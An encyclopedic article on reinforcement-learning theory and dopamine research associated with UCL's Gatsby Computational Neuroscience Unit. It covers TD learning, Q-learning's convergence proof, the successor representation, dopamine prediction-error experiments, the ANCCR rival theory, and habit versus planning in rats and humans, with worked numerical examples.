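# Reinforcement learning and dopamine research at the UCL Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit

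## The Gatsby Unit and the theory of learning from reward

The Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit is a research centre at University College London (UCL) whose members use mathematics and computer models to study how brains perceive, learn and decide. It became a centre for the idea that animals learn from reward by rules much like those of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program improves by trial and error, guided only by rewards and penalties. The Unit opened in 1998 with money from the Gatsby Charitable Foundation, one of the Sainsbury family's trusts. *Pounds 10m centre to unlock brain's secrets* (Hinde, 1998) put the gift at £10 million, and Times Higher Education reported at the opening that the money was to last ten years. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, returned from Toronto to head the Unit. Peter Dayan, who had studied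 mathematics at Cambridge, came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as a founding member.

Dayan directed the Unit from 2002 to 2017 (Max Planck Society, *Curriculum Vitae*). In March 2017 he shared the Brain Prize, worth one million euros, with Ray Dolan of UCL and Wolfram Schultz of Cambridge for their analyses of how the brain recognises and processes reward (Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, *Peter Dayan wins world's biggest prize for neuroscience*, 2017). He moved to Tübingen in 2018 as a director of the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics. Maneesh Sahani now leads the Unit, where reward has become one subject among several. The Unit's call for doctoral applications by May 2026 lists reinforcement learning in brains and machines among its topics. Cashin-Garbutt (2025) described a study of dopamine and long-term learning by an Oxford laboratory and the group of Andrew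 Saxe, who holds a joint post at the Unit and the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, the experimental institute in the same building. At the two centres' joint symposium in June 2026, however, the Unit's speakers talked about memory and about the stimulation of neural circuits (Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, *Asking hard questions*, 2026).

Much of the theory behind the Unit's reputation is older than the Unit. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced temporal-difference learning, a way to improve predictions from one moment to the next, in the early 1980s. Chris Watkins extended it to the choice of actions in his 1989 Cambridge thesis. Dayan wrote his early papers in the posts he held before London, which are listed in Academia Europaea's *Peter Dayan*. His doctoral years at Edinburgh led to two 1992 proofs that rules of this kind reach correct answers. In 1993, the year he left the Salk Institute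 in California for Toronto, he published the successor representation, a way to store where each situation tends to lead. He was at MIT when Schultz, Dayan and Montague proposed in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997) that dopamine neurons signal errors in the prediction of reward. The 2005 theory of how habit and planning share control of behaviour did come from the Unit.

### States, rewards and values

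In reinforcement learning, a state is the situation the learner is in, such as a junction in a maze or the second after a light comes on. An action takes the learner from one state to another, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward is a number the learner receives at a step, and a punishment is a negative reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The theory assumes that the odds of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, not on how the learner got there. Mathematicians call such a world a Markov decision process.

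A good policy earns a large total of reward over time, and may have to pass up a small reward now for a larger one later. The value of a state is therefore the whole sum of future reward that the learner can expect from it:

V(t) = E[r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …]

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, E is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps away adds 0.81 to the present value.

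A learner could estimate values by waiting until all the rewards had come in and then going back to correct each prediction. It would have to remember every state it had passed through in the meantime. Sutton and Barto's method avoids the wait. The value equation implies that neighbouring values must agree with each other, because the value now equals the present reward plus the discounted value one step later:

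V(t) = E[r(t) + γV(t+1)]

Early in learning the estimates break this rule, and the size of the breach is the temporal-difference (TD) error:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

The learner can compute δ(t) as soon as it reaches the next state. It then moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards the new one, V(t) ← V(t) + αδ(t), where α is the learning rate. The error is positive when things have turned out better than the learner predicted or have just begun to look better, and negative when they have turned out worse or begun to look worse.

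Experiments on animals inspired the method. Schultz and colleagues give the example of blocking. A rat first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then adds a sound to the light, and the same food follows. The rat learns nothing about the sound, even though food always follows it. Pairing the two is evidently not enough for learning; the food must also be unexpected, and the light already predicts it. Older psychological theories, such as the Rescorla–Wagner rule, explained this with one prediction error per trial. TD learning computes an error at every moment within the trial, so an unexpected cue that predicts food can produce an error before the food arrives.

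### A cue, a delay and a reward

In a small example that can be worked by hand, a light (the cue) comes on without warning, and a reward of 1 follows after a pause (the delay). The learning rate is 0.5, there is no discounting (γ = 1), and all values start at 0. Because the cue is unpredictable, the state before it keeps a value of 0, so the error when the cue appears equals the cue's value at that moment.

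| Trial | Error when the cue appears | Error as the delay begins | Error at the reward | Cue's value afterwards | Delay's value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

On the first trial the reward is completely unexpected, so the error is 1. This raises the delay's value to 0.5, but the cue's value stays at 0 because the delay was still worth nothing when it followed the cue. On the second trial the delay's value of 0.5 exceeds the cue's value of 0, so the cue gains 0.25. The error at the reward is now only 0.5. By the third trial the cue itself produces an error of 0.25, and the error at the reward has fallen to 0.25. With more trials, the error at the cue rises towards 1 and the error at the reward falls towards 0. If the reward is then omitted, the error at that moment is −1. The 1997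 paper matched this pattern to recordings from dopamine neurons.

The example assumes that the learner has a separate state for the delay. Once the light has gone off, nothing in the outside world marks the passing seconds, so the learner must track them internally. Schultz and colleagues gave their model a separate internal signal for every time step after the cue, each with its own adjustable weight. They admitted that "virtually nothing is known" about how brains represent a stimulus over such stretches of time. With a different state representation, the same learning rule predicts different errors at different moments.

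### Q-learning and its proof

To choose a turn from the values of junctions, a rat must also know where each turning leads. Watkins removed this requirement by giving values to actions. He recalls on Royal Holloway's *Turing Award 2025* page that Sutton handed him some papers at a workshop in California in 1987, including a 1983 paper on balancing a pole. He read it repeatedly on the flight home, sure that some wider theory must explain why its algorithm worked. He found the theory in his employer's library, in a 1962 book on dynamic programming, a family of methods for computing the best policy when all the odds and rewards are known in advance. Watkins wondered whether an animal living in such a world without knowing its structure could reach the same policy one step at a time.

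His answer, in Watkins (1989), in *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, was Q-learning. The learner stores a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. After taking the action, it receives a reward r, arrives in a new state s′ and makes one correction:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term in square brackets is again a TD error. "Max" picks the action a′ that the learner currently estimates to be best in the new state. The correction uses that action even if the learner then does something else, so the learner can try poor actions and still learn what the best policy would earn. Q-learning is a form of model-free control because the learner doesn't need a map of its world, whereas model-based control uses a learned map to work out consequences.

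The thesis contained only a sketch of a proof that the numbers come out right. Dayan, then a graduate student, contacted Watkins to point out that the sketch did not establish convergence with probability 1, meaning that all runs of experience, apart from freak sequences with no chance of occurring, end at the correct values. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, supplied the full proof for a world with finitely many states and actions. It has four main conditions:

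- The learner keeps a table with a separate entry for each pair of state and action. Watkins had already shown that the rule may fail with other ways of storing the numbers.
- Rewards have a fixed upper limit in size.
- The learner tries every action in every state without end.
- The step sizes α for each pair shrink at a suitable rate. Their sum must be infinite, so that the learner can get away from any wrong starting value, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that chance fluctuations die out. The series 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on qualifies.

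The constant 0.5 in the three-trial example does not meet this condition. That causes no problem there because the reward is certain, but if the reward came on only half the trials, the values would keep fluctuating forever.

The proof uses an imaginary card game. Each card records the state, action, reward, next state and step size from one step of the learner's experience. The cards form a pile in order of time, with the learner's starting values at the bottom. To play an action in some state, a player takes cards off the top until one matches both, then tosses a coin whose chance of heads equals the step size on the card. If it lands heads, the player collects the reward, moves to the next state on the card and continues with the cards below; otherwise, the player keeps searching. A player who reaches the bottom collects the starting value. Watkins and Dayan showed that the best average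 score in this game equals the current Q value. They then showed that, as the pile grows, the odds and rewards in the game approach those of the real world, so the best scores must approach the true values as well.

The theorem guarantees that the values will eventually be correct if the learner tries every action often enough, but it gives no time by which they will be good and no method for choosing actions to meet that condition. Watkins himself calls reinforcement learning, in a sense, "half an algorithm", with the control of exploration as the other half.

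### Looking back more than one step

The 1992 theorem also covers only corrections that reach back a single step. With such corrections, the first reward in the three-trial example left the cue's value unchanged. Sutton's TD(λ) uses each error to correct earlier predictions too, with a weight that is multiplied by λ for each step back. When λ is 0, it is the one-step rule. In the example, the first reward would immediately raise the cue's value to 0.25 if λ were 0.5, and to 0.5 if λ were 1.

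Sutton had proved in 1988 that the estimates of the one-step rule approach the true values on average. Dayan's *The Convergence of TD(λ) for General λ* (1992) used part of Watkins's analysis to extend that result to the other settings of λ. Dayan also adapted the Q-learning theorem to prove that a slightly modified version of TD converges with probability 1. He further showed that TD(λ) still converges when the learner's descriptions of different states overlap, so that one description is a blend of others, but the values it reaches differ from those that best fit the rewards received.

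### The successor representation

Dayan had taken up that question before. In *Navigating through Temporal Difference* (1990), he changed how a program coded its position in a grid and found that a particular kind of learned code improved its performance. His successor representation of 1993 went further and described each state by the states that tend to follow it.

The derivation is short. Let r be the list of rewards in all the states, and T the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other one under the learner's present policy. The values of all the states are then V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + …, where the first term is the reward here, the second the average reward one step ahead, and so on. As *Reward Bases* sets out, it takes only a regrouping to write this as

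V = Mr, with M = I + γT + γ²T² + …

where I, the identity matrix, counts the state in which the learner already stands. Each row of M belongs to one starting state and holds the number of visits that the learner can expect to make to every other state, with later visits counting for less. M holds no rewards at all. A learner can acquire it by the TD rule, with visits in the place of rewards.

If a learner walks through three rooms, A, B and C, in that order, with γ at 0.9 and food worth 10 in C, the row for A is 1, 0.9, 0.81, and so A is worth 8.1. If the food then moves to B, the same row gives A a value of 9 once the learner has found the food there and corrected r, without another walk from A. A learner that stored only values would have to walk from A again, probably many times, before its value for A was accurate.

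A change of route is harder to handle. Suppose the food is back in C, but the door out of B now opens into an empty room, D. A learner placed in B discovers this and starts to correct the row for B. The row for A still predicts 0.81 visits to C, so A keeps its value of 8.1 although the food is out of reach. The learner can correct this only by making new walks from A. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) explains that this happens because M is compiled from the table T and discards the individual steps from which it was built. A planner that had kept T would change one entry and recalculate the rest.

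Even when only the rewards change, M is limited because its counts apply to the policy the learner followed while acquiring it. V = Mr immediately gives the correct values for continuing with that policy, which may no longer be the best one.

### From proofs to brains

A convergence proof shows that a rule learns correct values under certain conditions, which no animal fully meets. A rat cannot try every action infinitely often, and nobody knows whether its brain stores values in anything like a table. These gaps are only weak evidence against the theory, since a rule may work well where no one has proved that it must. The more serious problem is that many rules reach the same values. One-step TD learning, TD(λ), the successor representation and planning from a full map can all lead an animal to the same food by the same path, so good choices are little evidence of which one an animal uses.

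The learning rules differ in how they reach their results, and experimenters can measure the differences. The rules make different predictions about whether moving a reward or moving a door will disrupt an animal's choices. They also predict different errors during learning. If a neuron carries the one-step TD error, its response to the reward must fade with training while its response to the cue grows, and its firing must dip when an expected reward does not arrive.

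## Does dopamine carry a prediction error? Recordings and manipulations in animals

Dopamine neurons lie in two small regions of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Their fibres reach much of the forebrain, including the striatum, which helps select actions and whose lower part contains the nucleus accumbens. Schultz and colleagues started from older evidence that these cells matter for reward. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong the effects of dopamine. Rats press a bar to stimulate dopamine pathways electrically, often in preference to food, and they learn to press for food more slowly when given drugs that block dopamine receptors. This evidence did not show what single neurons do from one second to the next.

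In *A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning*, Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996) proposed a theory to explain recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys by Schultz's laboratory, then at Fribourg in Switzerland. In one of the laboratory's experiments, the monkey reached into a covered box that held a piece of apple on the end of a wire. Over 80% of the neurons fired a burst when the monkey touched the apple, but not when it only moved its arm or touched a bare wire. Once the monkey had learned to reach when the door of the box opened, 77% of the neurons fired a burst at the door's opening and did not respond to the apple.

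According to the 1997 paper, 55 to 80% of neurons showed each kind of response. In its best-known example, a monkey learned over several days to touch a lever when a small light came on, after which it received fruit juice. In the table, the juice is worth 1, there is no discounting, and the TD error is the reward plus the new prediction minus the old one.

| Event | Response of most neurons | TD error |
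|---|---|---|
| Juice comes without warning | Burst | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| The light comes on, after training | Burst | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Juice comes as predicted | No change | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Predicted juice fails to come | Pause | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

The pause is the most informative of these matches. It came more than a second after the light, with no external event to trigger it, so it cannot be explained as a response to pleasant or striking events. The neurons must have had access to information about when the juice was due.

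Montague and colleagues also drew on two versions of a lever task. In both, one light showed the monkey which lever to press and a later light was the signal to go. The dopamine neurons did not respond to the second light when it always followed the first by exactly one second, but they fired a burst when the delay varied at random between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds. The second light led to juice in both versions, but it changed what the monkey could expect only when its timing was unpredictable.

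The model fit the recordings less well when the timing of the juice changed. When juice came half a second early or late, the neurons burst at the new time, but they paused at the usual time only if the juice was late. Schultz and colleagues counted this result as support for the model. However, their model used a separate signal for each time step, and these signals would continue after early juice, producing a pause at the usual time in that case too. The model no longer predicts this pause if the juice ends the waiting state. This small fix changes the state representation but not the learning rule, as do many later defences of TD learning.

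### Novelty, punishment and the pace of work

The 1997 paper named other gaps besides the question of how brains keep time. Puffs of air to the hand and drops of salt water in the mouth did not produce the usual burst, and very few neurons responded to cues for unpleasant events, so punishment might need another system. A single number broadcast to the forebrain also does not identify what was better than expected, so an animal taught by it might learn to approach food when it is thirsty. New objects also set off bursts for the first few presentations, although they had never brought any reward.

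In *Dopamine: Generalization and Bonuses* (2002), Sham Kakade and Dayan, both at the Gatsby Unit, proposed that the brain treats new things as if they carried a bonus, which fades with familiarity. The bonus encourages exploration, and a learner that only repeats what has worked so far may never find anything better. A bonus that acts as extra reward can distort the animal's choices, but one that temporarily adds to the value of a state leaves the best policy unchanged, because the animal gains it on entering the state and loses it on leaving. In both cases, the dopamine burst to novelty becomes part of a TD error.

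Dopamine neurons fire only a few times a second at rest, so their rate has little room to fall to signal punishment. In *Opponent Interactions Between Serotonin and Dopamine* (2002), Kakade, Dayan and Nathaniel Daw of Carnegie Mellon University proposed that brief changes in serotonin, another chemical messenger, carry the error in predicting punishment. This was largely conjecture, because physiologists had far fewer recordings from serotonin neurons than from dopamine neurons to check it against.

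*Tonic Dopamine: Opportunity Costs and the Control of Response Vigor* (Niv, Daw, Joel and Dayan, 2007) dealt with the slowly varying background level of dopamine, which the prediction-error theory had left out. In its model, an animal that takes time τ over an action spends effort C/τ and forgoes reward R̄τ, where R̄ is its average reward per second. The sum of effort and forgone reward is smallest when τ = √(C/R̄). If rewards become four times as frequent, the animal should therefore work twice as fast, even at actions that bring no immediate reward. Niv and colleagues suggested that background dopamine carries R̄. That would explain why animals with too little dopamine are slow to act, which a signal used only for learning does not explain.

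### Stimulating and silencing the neurons

A dopamine burst that matches the TD error may still be a by-product of learning that happens elsewhere. A blocking experiment can test this. In blocking, a rat learns nothing about an added cue because the food is already fully predicted. If a dopamine burst acts as the error, triggering one artificially at the time of the food should make the rat learn about the added cue.

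Steinberg and colleagues ran this test in 2013 with optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that a laser can switch them on or off. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) recount in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* that stimulating dopamine neurons was enough to unblock learning in rats. Chang and colleagues later found that briefly silencing the neurons mimicked a negative prediction error.

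These experiments establish that dopamine can cause learning, which recordings alone could not do, but not that the natural burst does so by acting as an error. The Dudman laboratory's *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* tested whether dopamine instead sets how much an animal learns from an error computed elsewhere. In its model, trials on which a mouse licks in preparation for the reward have, on average, a negative error. Extra dopamine on those trials should therefore reduce preparatory licking if it speeds up learning, but increase it if dopamine acts as a positive error or a simple reinforcer. The results favored the learning-rate account. Steinberg's result is hard to explain on that account, because a faster learning rate multiplied by an error of zero still produces no learning. For the account to hold, some error must have remained in the blocked rats.

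In 2017 Sharpe and colleagues found that dopamine also supports learning when no reward is present. They adapted blocking to neutral cues, so that rats learned only that one cue followed another. When a new cue was added alongside the first, a burst of dopamine at the start of the second cue restored the learning about the new cue that blocking would have prevented. After the second cue had later come to predict food, the rats looked for food when they met the added cue. The first stage involved no reward to predict, so a reward prediction error could not have arisen there.

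### Many neurons, many errors

Since 1997 other laboratories have found the prediction-error pattern in several species and with several recording methods. It is clearest in neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens. Dopamine neurons elsewhere differ in their activity and in the genes they express, and many show nothing like a reward prediction error. Even in the first monkeys, only 55 to 80% of the recorded dopamine neurons showed the pattern. The activity of some neurons tracks the animal's movements or its recent history of rewards, and some respond when one reward replaces another of equal worth.

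Dudhabhate and Costa classify such findings by how much of TD learning they contradict. Several groups have kept the theory's learning rule but revised the theory to include parallel values and state representations, each with its own errors, to account for the variety. In the *Reward Bases* model, for example, separate values for food and water, weighted by current need, would explain why a thirsty animal approaches food.

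The theory needs a similar revision to account for differences in discounting. In *Multi-Timescale Reinforcement Learning in the Brain*, Masset and colleagues (2025) found that individual dopamine neurons in mice discount delayed rewards at different rates. Values computed at several rates carry more information than a single value. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 0.81 now and a reward of 1 two steps away have the same value. With γ at 0.5, they are worth 0.81 and 0.25, so a brain that has values at both discount factors can tell the rewards apart.

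Dopamine that climbs steadily as an animal nears a reward, first reported in 2013, was harder to explain as a prediction error, because a fully predicted reward should produce no error on the way. The ramp might instead carry value itself and motivate the animal. But TD learning also produces ramps if value curves upwards steeply enough near the goal, and Kevin Lloyd and Dayan had suggested in 2015 that some prediction errors are predictable. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* found ramps only when the gap between trials was short relative to the trial. The newest account, by Priestley and Akam (2026), produces ramps by combining two types of learning. Krausz et al. (2023) found that dopamine in rats navigating a maze followed the reward expected from each place. These expectations spread between neighbouring places, as TD learning predicts, but the rats also inferred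 them from the maze's layout.

Dudhabhate and Costa count learning without reward among the findings that TD learning cannot explain. Costa has a stake in the question as lead author of a 2025 paper, *Striatal Dopamine Signals Errors in Prediction Across Different Informational Domains*, which argues that dopamine's prediction errors extend beyond value. Whether the findings contradict TD learning depends on how one defines it. They rule out an error in reward alone, but not an error computed one step at a time, because the successor representation uses the TD rule to learn which situations follow which. Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman proposed in 2018 that dopamine carries a generalised error of this sort.

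### A rival that works backwards from rewards

ANCCR would replace the learning rule itself. Jeong and colleagues, in Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, proposed it in 2022. In TD learning, an animal learns what follows a cue. In ANCCR it learns, each time a reward arrives, which cues came before it, and dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning. The animal then turns this backward probability into a forecast by Bayes' rule:

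P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

The two probabilities can differ widely. If a tone precedes every reward but only one tone in ten leads to a reward, the backward probability is 100% and the forward probability is 10%.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, tested the theories against each other at Harvard. Thirsty mice learned that odour A was followed by water in three quarters of trials and odour B never was. Six mice then continued with the same training. Eleven also received water without warning in three quarters of the previously empty trials. Another 12 (13 in one analysis) received the same extra water, but always after a new odour, C.

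Licking to odour A fell in the mice given unannounced water and held steady in those given announced water. Dopamine responses to A fell sharply in the eight recorded mice given unannounced water. The fall was smaller, but still statistically significant, in the five given announced water. A simple measure of contingency, the chance of water with odour A minus the chance without it, cannot explain the difference between the groups, because it drops from 0.75 to 0.25 in both.

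TD learning can explain it through the value of waiting. The error when odour A appears is the discounted value just after its onset minus the value of waiting just before. If water may also come unannounced at any moment, waiting has a higher value, so the error is smaller. If another odour always precedes that extra water, the water is further off, and discounting keeps the value of waiting lower.

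The explanation works only with the right state representation. A model with no states between trials predicted no change in either group, and one that timed the whole gap perfectly predicted a fall in both. The best model had two waiting states, one for just after a trial and one for shortly before the next, and the animal became steadily more certain that it was in the later one. Licking in the group with unannounced water supported this model, because the mice stopped licking after odour B and slowly started again as the next trial approached.

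This freedom to choose the states makes TD learning hard to refute. Qian and colleagues partly addressed this problem with small neural networks that received only the odours and the water as input and learned from TD errors. The networks developed similar states on their own and reproduced the results. ANCCR failed to reproduce them under any of about 21,000 combinations of settings, because the overall rates of cues and rewards were so similar in the two groups.

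In January 2026, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues replied in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* that mice generalise between cues that lead to the same reward. When odour C signals the extra water, each reward still follows a cue that the mouse treats as partly equivalent to A, and this protects the memory of A. They pointed out that Qian's mice had learned about odour C unusually fast. ANCCR fits Qian's data when generalisation is added, but this assumption too was added after the result.

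A new experiment gave Jeong and colleagues a stronger argument. Mice learned that two tones, A and B, were each followed by sugar water half the time. Some then heard A alone without reward until they stopped licking, and they relearned within a few trials when the rewards returned. Others received rewarded B trials mixed in with the unrewarded A trials. They relearned A as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% never relearned it. Relearning was similarly slow when the rewarded B trials began only after the response to A had been gone for more than two days. ANCCR predicts this because every reward that arrives without A weakens the backward link to A. Silencing dopamine neurons when those rewards arrived preserved the memory. The type of network that Qian and colleagues had used did not reproduce the difference between the first two groups.

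Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, from the same laboratory, challenged a more basic assumption, that more pairings mean more learning. Two groups of 19 mice heard a short tone before each drop of sugar water. Mice with 60 seconds between trials needed 94 trials on average to learn, excluding two that never did, while mice with 600 seconds between trials needed 8.8. Both groups therefore took roughly an hour and a half of training. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second. The number of trials needed was inversely proportional to the time between them from 30 to 600 seconds, but not at an hour, where mice needed 3.6 trials instead of the predicted 1.3.

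Control groups ruled out several simpler explanations. Mice with 60-second gaps still learned slowly when they had only six trials a day, even if they then stayed in the apparatus for most of an hour. Learning depended on the time between rewards rather than the time between tones. When only half the tones brought sugar water, mice needed 45 rewards to learn.

ANCCR implies such a rule. The animal updates the backward probability only at rewards, but it updates the overall rates of cues and rewards continuously. Bayes' rule is valid only if these estimates cover the same stretch of the past, so when rewards are ten times rarer, each must count ten times as much. Namboodiri said in PsyPost's *Neuroscientists just upended our understanding of Pavlovian learning* that the team had expected its first experiments to prove this prediction wrong. In TD learning, the learning rate is a free parameter.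 When Burke and colleagues made the rate in a TD model proportional to the interval, the model fitted the licking nearly as well as ANCCR did, though it still needed more total training at long intervals. They rightly call the change ad hoc, since nothing in TD learning requires it.

They also looked for the dip in dopamine at omitted rewards. In six mice rewarded half the time, the dopamine response to the tone emerged after 25 omissions, but the dip emerged only after 107. Basic TD learning predicts the reverse order. In the worked example of the light and the delay, the delay is worth 0.5 after one trial and the cue is still worth nothing, so an omission on the second trial would give an error of −0.5 before the cue produced any error. The greater difficulty of detecting a dip is unlikely to explain the gap, since the response to the tone had almost reached its final size before the dip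 reached half of its own. Burke and colleagues accept that a TD model could fit if mice learned the timing of the reward only after learning that the tone predicts it.

TD's defenders do not appear to have published a reply. They may be able to explain the late dips just by changing the state representation again. The spacing rule is the more serious challenge, because they would have to derive the learning rate from the theory instead of adjusting it to each experiment.

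## Habit and planning: experiments on rats and people

A stored value, however an animal learns it, represents only how much reward to expect, not what the reward is. A rat that pressed a lever only because pressing had a high stored value would keep pressing after it stopped liking the food. Psychologists test for this with outcome devaluation. They train a hungry rat to press a lever and then enter a food tray to collect a pellet. Next they either let the rat eat its fill of the pellets or pair the pellets with illness. They then bring back the lever but deliver no food, so the rat cannot learn from new pellets that pressing is no longer worthwhile.

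After moderate training, rats press a lever for food much less if the food has lost its value. After long training on a single lever, they keep pressing anyway. Psychologists call the first behaviour goal-directed and the second habitual. Planning can explain goal-directed behaviour and stored values can explain habitual behaviour, but neither can explain both.

Brain damage can remove either kind of control. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, the upper outer part of the striatum, learn the task fairly normally but remain sensitive to devaluation however long they train. Loss of the dopamine supply to this area has the same effect. Rats with damage to the prelimbic area of the prefrontal cortex ignore devaluation even after only moderate training, as do rats with damage to the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum. Habit and planning therefore both depend on the striatum, and planning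 also depends on the prefrontal cortex. Because each kind of control can take over when the other is lost, the brain probably learns in both ways at once.

### Choosing the more certain estimate

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan argued that the brain keeps separate systems for habit and planning because each is more accurate in some circumstances. They proposed that when the two disagree, the brain should follow whichever is more certain. All three worked at the Gatsby Unit, Niv jointly with the Hebrew University.

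Their first system, the tree search, is model-based. It learns how likely each action is to lead to each situation and what the final outcomes are worth. To value a lever press, it works through the branches: the press delivers a pellet, entering the tray obtains it, and the pellet is worth a certain amount at the moment. The second system, the cache, is model-free and learns its stored values by a version of Q-learning.

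In the model, each system assigns probabilities to the possible values of an action. The mean is its estimate and the variance is its uncertainty. For every action, the model uses the estimate with the smaller variance and discards the other. Suppose that after devaluation the tree's estimate for pressing is 0.1, with a variance of 0.01, while the cache's is still 0.9, with a variance of 0.02. The rat acts on 0.1 and mostly stops pressing. If longer training had reduced the cache's variance to 0.005, the rat would act on 0.9 and keep pressing for food it no longer wanted.

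Uncertainty here means ignorance of an action's value. A rat that knows a lever gives a reward exactly half the time is certain of the lever's value, even though each outcome is left to chance. Both systems start out ignorant, and neither ever becomes fully certain, because the world may change and old experience gradually becomes less relevant. Each system also has its own weakness. The cache uses experience inefficiently, because the effect of a reward spreads back through its stored values one step at a time. The tree applies each experience to all its estimates at once, but every step of its search adds some error, which represents the shortcuts a real brain must take. The balance between these weaknesses accounts for four findings in rats.

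| Action and training | Effect of devaluation | Explanation in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Lever, moderate training | Rats press less | Experience is scarce, and the tree makes better use of it |
| Lever, long training, one food | Rats press on | The cache has enough experience, and the tree's two-step search adds error |
| Lever and chain, long training, a different food for each | Rats respond less | Experience covers more situations, so the cache is still short of it |
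| Food tray, long training | Rats enter less | The tray is one step closer to the food, so the search adds less error |

The evidence for the last row is thin. In the experiment that Daw and colleagues used, the effect was significant only when the normal rats were pooled with two groups of rats with brain damage.

The paper simulated existing results to reproduce their pattern, not to fit the rats' rates of pressing, and reported no new experiment. The second row also depends on the assumed search error. Without that error, the tree would always be at least as certain as the cache, and no habit would ever form. It is reasonable to assume that planning is difficult, but the modellers chose how difficult to make it in the model.

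Rats often have to taste a food after it has been devalued before they press a lever less for it. The usual explanation is that the planning system must learn the food's new value. In the 2005 model, tasting the food instead makes the planning system's estimates more certain, which lets that system take control from the habit system. The model therefore makes the testable prediction that rats whose habit system is disabled should not need to taste the food first.

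### The two-step task

A devaluation experiment changes the value of a reward only once, so it yields little information about each animal. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman, Dayan, Dolan and colleagues devised a task that repeats the test on every trial. Seventeen adults each did 201 trials in a brain scanner.

On each trial the participant first chose between two Tibetan characters. One led to one coloured screen 70% of the time (the common transition) and to another 30% of the time (the rare transition). The other character had the opposite odds. Participants knew that each character led mainly to one screen, but had to discover which. Each screen offered a second choice between two options, either of which might pay money. Each option's chance of paying drifted slowly between 25% and 75%, so participants had to keep learning.

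Suppose a participant values the first screen at 0.4 and the second at 0.8, judging each by its better option. Planning then gives the two first-stage actions these values:

First action: 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52

Second action: 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.68

The participant nevertheless tries the first action, lands on the second screen by a rare transition, and wins. Model-free learning raises the value of the first action, because a reward followed it. A planner instead raises the value of the second screen, say to 0.9. The first action is now worth 0.55 and the second 0.75, so the planner has even more reason to choose the second action. Researchers can tell the two strategies apart by looking at choices after rare transitions, since both strategies favour repeating a rewarded choice after a common one.

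The standard model of the task blends the two strategies, as in the version set out by Kool et al. (2017):

Q = w × Q(planning) + (1 − w) × Q(model-free)

If w is 0.39 and the stored model-free values are 0.8 for the first action and 0.5 for the second, the blended values are about 0.70 and 0.60. The participant will probably repeat the first action, although planning alone favours the second.

Daw and colleagues found a median of 0.39. Participants tended to repeat a first choice that had led to a reward, but less so after a rare transition. The blend fitted the group's choices better than either strategy alone. The evidence was weaker for individuals. A standard statistical test favoured the blend over pure model-free learning in only five of the 17 participants, and over pure planning in 14.

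The experiment tested whether people mix the strategies, but not whether certainty determines the mixture. The drifting rewards were meant to keep the balance steady, and the model gave each person a fixed w. Choices showed no shift towards habit during the session. Later work cited in *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* established that planning did not earn people much in the original task, so a low w may mean only that planning was not worth the effort.

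The brain scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. Earlier studies had found a signal resembling a reward prediction error in the ventral, or lower, striatum. A mixture of model-free and model-based predictions explained this signal better than model-free predictions alone, and the model-based share tended to be larger in people whose choices showed more planning. This result was less expected, because a signal from a separate model-free system should have reflected only model-free predictions, even in people who planned.

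This is hard to reconcile with the strict separation that the 2005 model assumed for simplicity. Daw and colleagues suggested that the planning system may help to train the stored values, so that a person can later act on the result of a plan without planning again. That would still allow each system to work alone after damage to the other. *Retrospective model based inference guides model free credit assignment* supports a similar cooperation, in which people work out afterwards what must have happened, and therefore which action model-free learning should credit. However, the scans cannot show that dopamine carries the mixed signal. Blood oxygen in the striatum also reflects local activity and input from the cortex, and the planning component could come from there.

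### Muddled instructions

Researchers who use the two-step task to identify planning assume that participants understand its structure. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare, then both in Zurich, began to doubt this while studying something else. They recount in *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* that rewards in their version of the task had a negative effect on choices, which neither model-free learning nor planning could explain. They suspected that people had misunderstood the task, so they replaced the abstract instructions with a story that gave each event a physical cause, and the evidence of model-free learning disappeared.

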